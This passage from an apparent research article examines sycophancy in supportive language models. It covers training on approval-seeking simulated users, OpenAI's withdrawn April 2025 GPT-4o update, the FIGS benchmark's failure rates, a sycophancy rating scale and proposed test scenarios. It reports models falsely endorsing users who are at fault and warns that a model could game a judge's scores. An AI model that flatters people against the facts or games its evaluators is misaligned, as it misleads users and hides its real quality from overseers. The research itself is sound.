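The experiments used one main model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated only the 50% condition with a second, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's endorsement rose too, but it also rose by 6 points in one run without approval-seekers. A larger model might tell users apart better and so endorse fewer of the wrong people. All the simulated users came from the Qwen3.6 family, and the effect depends on how strongly the simulator rewards agreement.

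*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assembled the Reddit posts and took the top comment on each as the verdict. These verdicts are an imperfect standard because commenters read only one side of the story and their views reflect the norms of one online community. Errors in the verdicts would lower the measured d′, but they can't easily explain why endorsement rises with the share of approval-seekers, because every trained model answered the same posts. The models were trained on conversations in Chinese and evaluated on single replies in English, so the evaluation doesn't show how they would handle a long argument with a user.

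Models that other groups had already released give some support outside the experiment. When a poster was at fault and had asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed the poster more often than their base models did. The rate rose by 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on the judge, for one of RLVER's own models, and from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. The researchers had predicted an effect in two of the models and clearly found it in only one. The released models differ from their base models in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

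Standard benchmarks didn't detect the change. Scores on EQ-Bench3 stayed between 48 and 58, with no relation to the share of approval-seekers, and scores on an existing sycophancy test changed by at most about 4 points for the Qwen models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues' measure of emotional validation didn't rise either. It counts most warm replies as validating, even if they include criticism of what the person did.

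### Why real users don't solve the problem

Replacing simulated users with people would remove the simulator's errors, but the test would still reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the endorsing model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In this and two related experiments with imagined conflicts, people rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality.

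A simulated user who preferred agreement would match these people's ratings well. A score that rewards sycophancy could therefore pass the validation study described in the previous section. These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from endorsement and how much from disapproval. But they show that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a conversation helped them deal with a conflict.

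OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model's scores on the company's tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. The episode shows that users can like a model that its developer has good reason to withdraw. It isn't evidence that the winner on SAGE's leaderboard was sycophantic, because that was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

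Some users notice the difference between agreement and understanding. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who wrote of ChatGPT's agreement, "It's validation, not understanding."

### Scoring support and honesty separately

One remedy is to give a model two separate scores, so that warmth can't make up for false agreement. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) do this with ten rules in *FIGS*. Seven concern sycophancy and include holding a position under pressure, changing it when new evidence arrives, and keeping praise and blame in proportion. Three concern what they call calibrated validation: acknowledging what the user shared, representing it accurately, and leaving personal decisions to the user.

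Suppose Maya wants to tell her manager that Dana is faking her illness, and her only evidence is the eleven shifts Dana missed. A model fails on sycophancy if it helps her write the accusation because she is upset, and on validation if it only explains why eleven absences don't prove dishonesty. To pass both, it could say that covering so many shifts has worn her down, then help her write a complaint that sticks to the dates of the absences and how they affected her.

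FIGS has 500 scenarios, 390 targeting sycophancy and 110 targeting validation. A simulated user sends five messages and reacts to each reply, usually by pressing for a particular answer. A judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 4 on both sycophancy and validation, and any score above 1 is a failure. A single-reply test would have missed 94% of the sycophancy failures, because they came after the model's first reply.

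Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first. They also gave four of the models a balanced prompt that asks for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows failure rates for two of these four:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
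|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A test of sycophancy alone would favour the accuracy-first prompt, but it would not show that, with that prompt, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared in two fifths of the validation scenarios. The balanced prompt avoids most of this problem, but the researchers tuned it to their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

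The failure rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote each scenario twice and, where possible, kept the version on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed. This makes the test harder and is unfair to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the eight tested models. The judge agreed reasonably well with people on held-out conversations, with weighted kappas of 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for validation. But one model plays all the users, and stronger simulators exposed more validation failures. The researchers advise against training on the judge's scores, because a model could learn to score well with this judge instead of becoming more honest or supportive.

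### Asking people whether a reply is sycophantic

Another remedy is to ask people who weren't part of a conversation to rate how sycophantic it looks. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for this with 877 raters. Its eight statements fall into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning their assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

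In one of the studies, raters scored chatbots instructed to agree and flatter at 4.09 out of 5 on average, and chatbots instructed to challenge the user at 2.70. Three language models could also tell the two kinds apart when they filled in the questionnaire for 838 conversations. But these chatbots were instructed to behave in opposite ways, so the results don't show that the scale can detect the smaller differences between ordinary models.

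The raters' views of empathy explain why SAGE's score is open to this problem. Raters tended to see chatbots that agreed uncritically as more empathetic, with a correlation of 0.34 in both main studies. They tended to trust obsequious chatbots less, but obsequiousness had no reliable relation to how empathetic a chatbot seemed. People apparently dislike obvious flattery but may mistake plain agreement for empathy, so a model that agrees without gushing could do well with human judges too.

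Researchers could apply the scale to SAGE's transcripts and check whether the emotion score rises with uncritical agreement. This would be only a partial check, because the scale doesn't consider whether the user is right. A model that supports Maya's view that eleven shifts is too many gets the same mark as one that supports her shouting at Dana. Rehani and colleagues also asked people to rate other people's conversations, and people may not notice uncritical agreement in their own.

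### When validation is what a person needs

These remedies shouldn't penalize every kind word. In the Tsinghua experiments, the untrained model failed to endorse 39% of the posters whom Reddit had judged blameless, and a lower threshold for endorsement gave more of them the right answer. Someone who can't stop blaming themselves may need to hear that they did nothing wrong, if that's true, and a model that agreed with their self-criticism would be sycophantic. In many other conversations, such as those about grief, people aren't asking whether they were right or wrong.

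Cheng, Yu and colleagues count emotional validation as a form of social sycophancy, partly because comfort without criticism may encourage dependence. By their measure, language models validate people's feelings in 76% of replies to requests for advice, compared with 22% for human advisers. But a model can accept that Maya is furious without accepting that she was right to shout. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between empathic support and endorsement in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They want companies to offer a mode that aims at people's long-term well-being instead of their approval in the moment. They also warn against paternalism and say that users should choose whether to be challenged, that the model should give reasons when it disagrees, and that users should be able to overrule it.

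A user's wish to be challenged or comforted can reasonably change how a model puts its answer, but not whether the answer is true. Researchers could test this with four versions of Maya, which combine two sets of facts with two hidden intentions:

| What happened | She wants to hear that she isn't at fault | She wants an honest opinion |
|---|---|---|
| She calmly told Dana that she couldn't cover any more shifts | Reassure her that this was fair | Say that it was fair, and why |
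| She shouted at Dana in front of a patient | Acknowledge her exhaustion, then say gently that shouting was unfair | Say directly that it was unfair, without ignoring how tired she was |

A model that agrees with everybody gives the right verdict only in the top row, and one that always finds fault is right only in the bottom row. Several people should judge the facts beforehand, given both Maya's and Dana's sides of the story. With enough scenarios like these, researchers could calculate d′ and c for whole conversations and publish them with the emotion score and the share of users who want approval. The emotion score would still be useful in the bottom row, where it would show whether one model loses 5 points when it tells Maya the truth while another loses 30.
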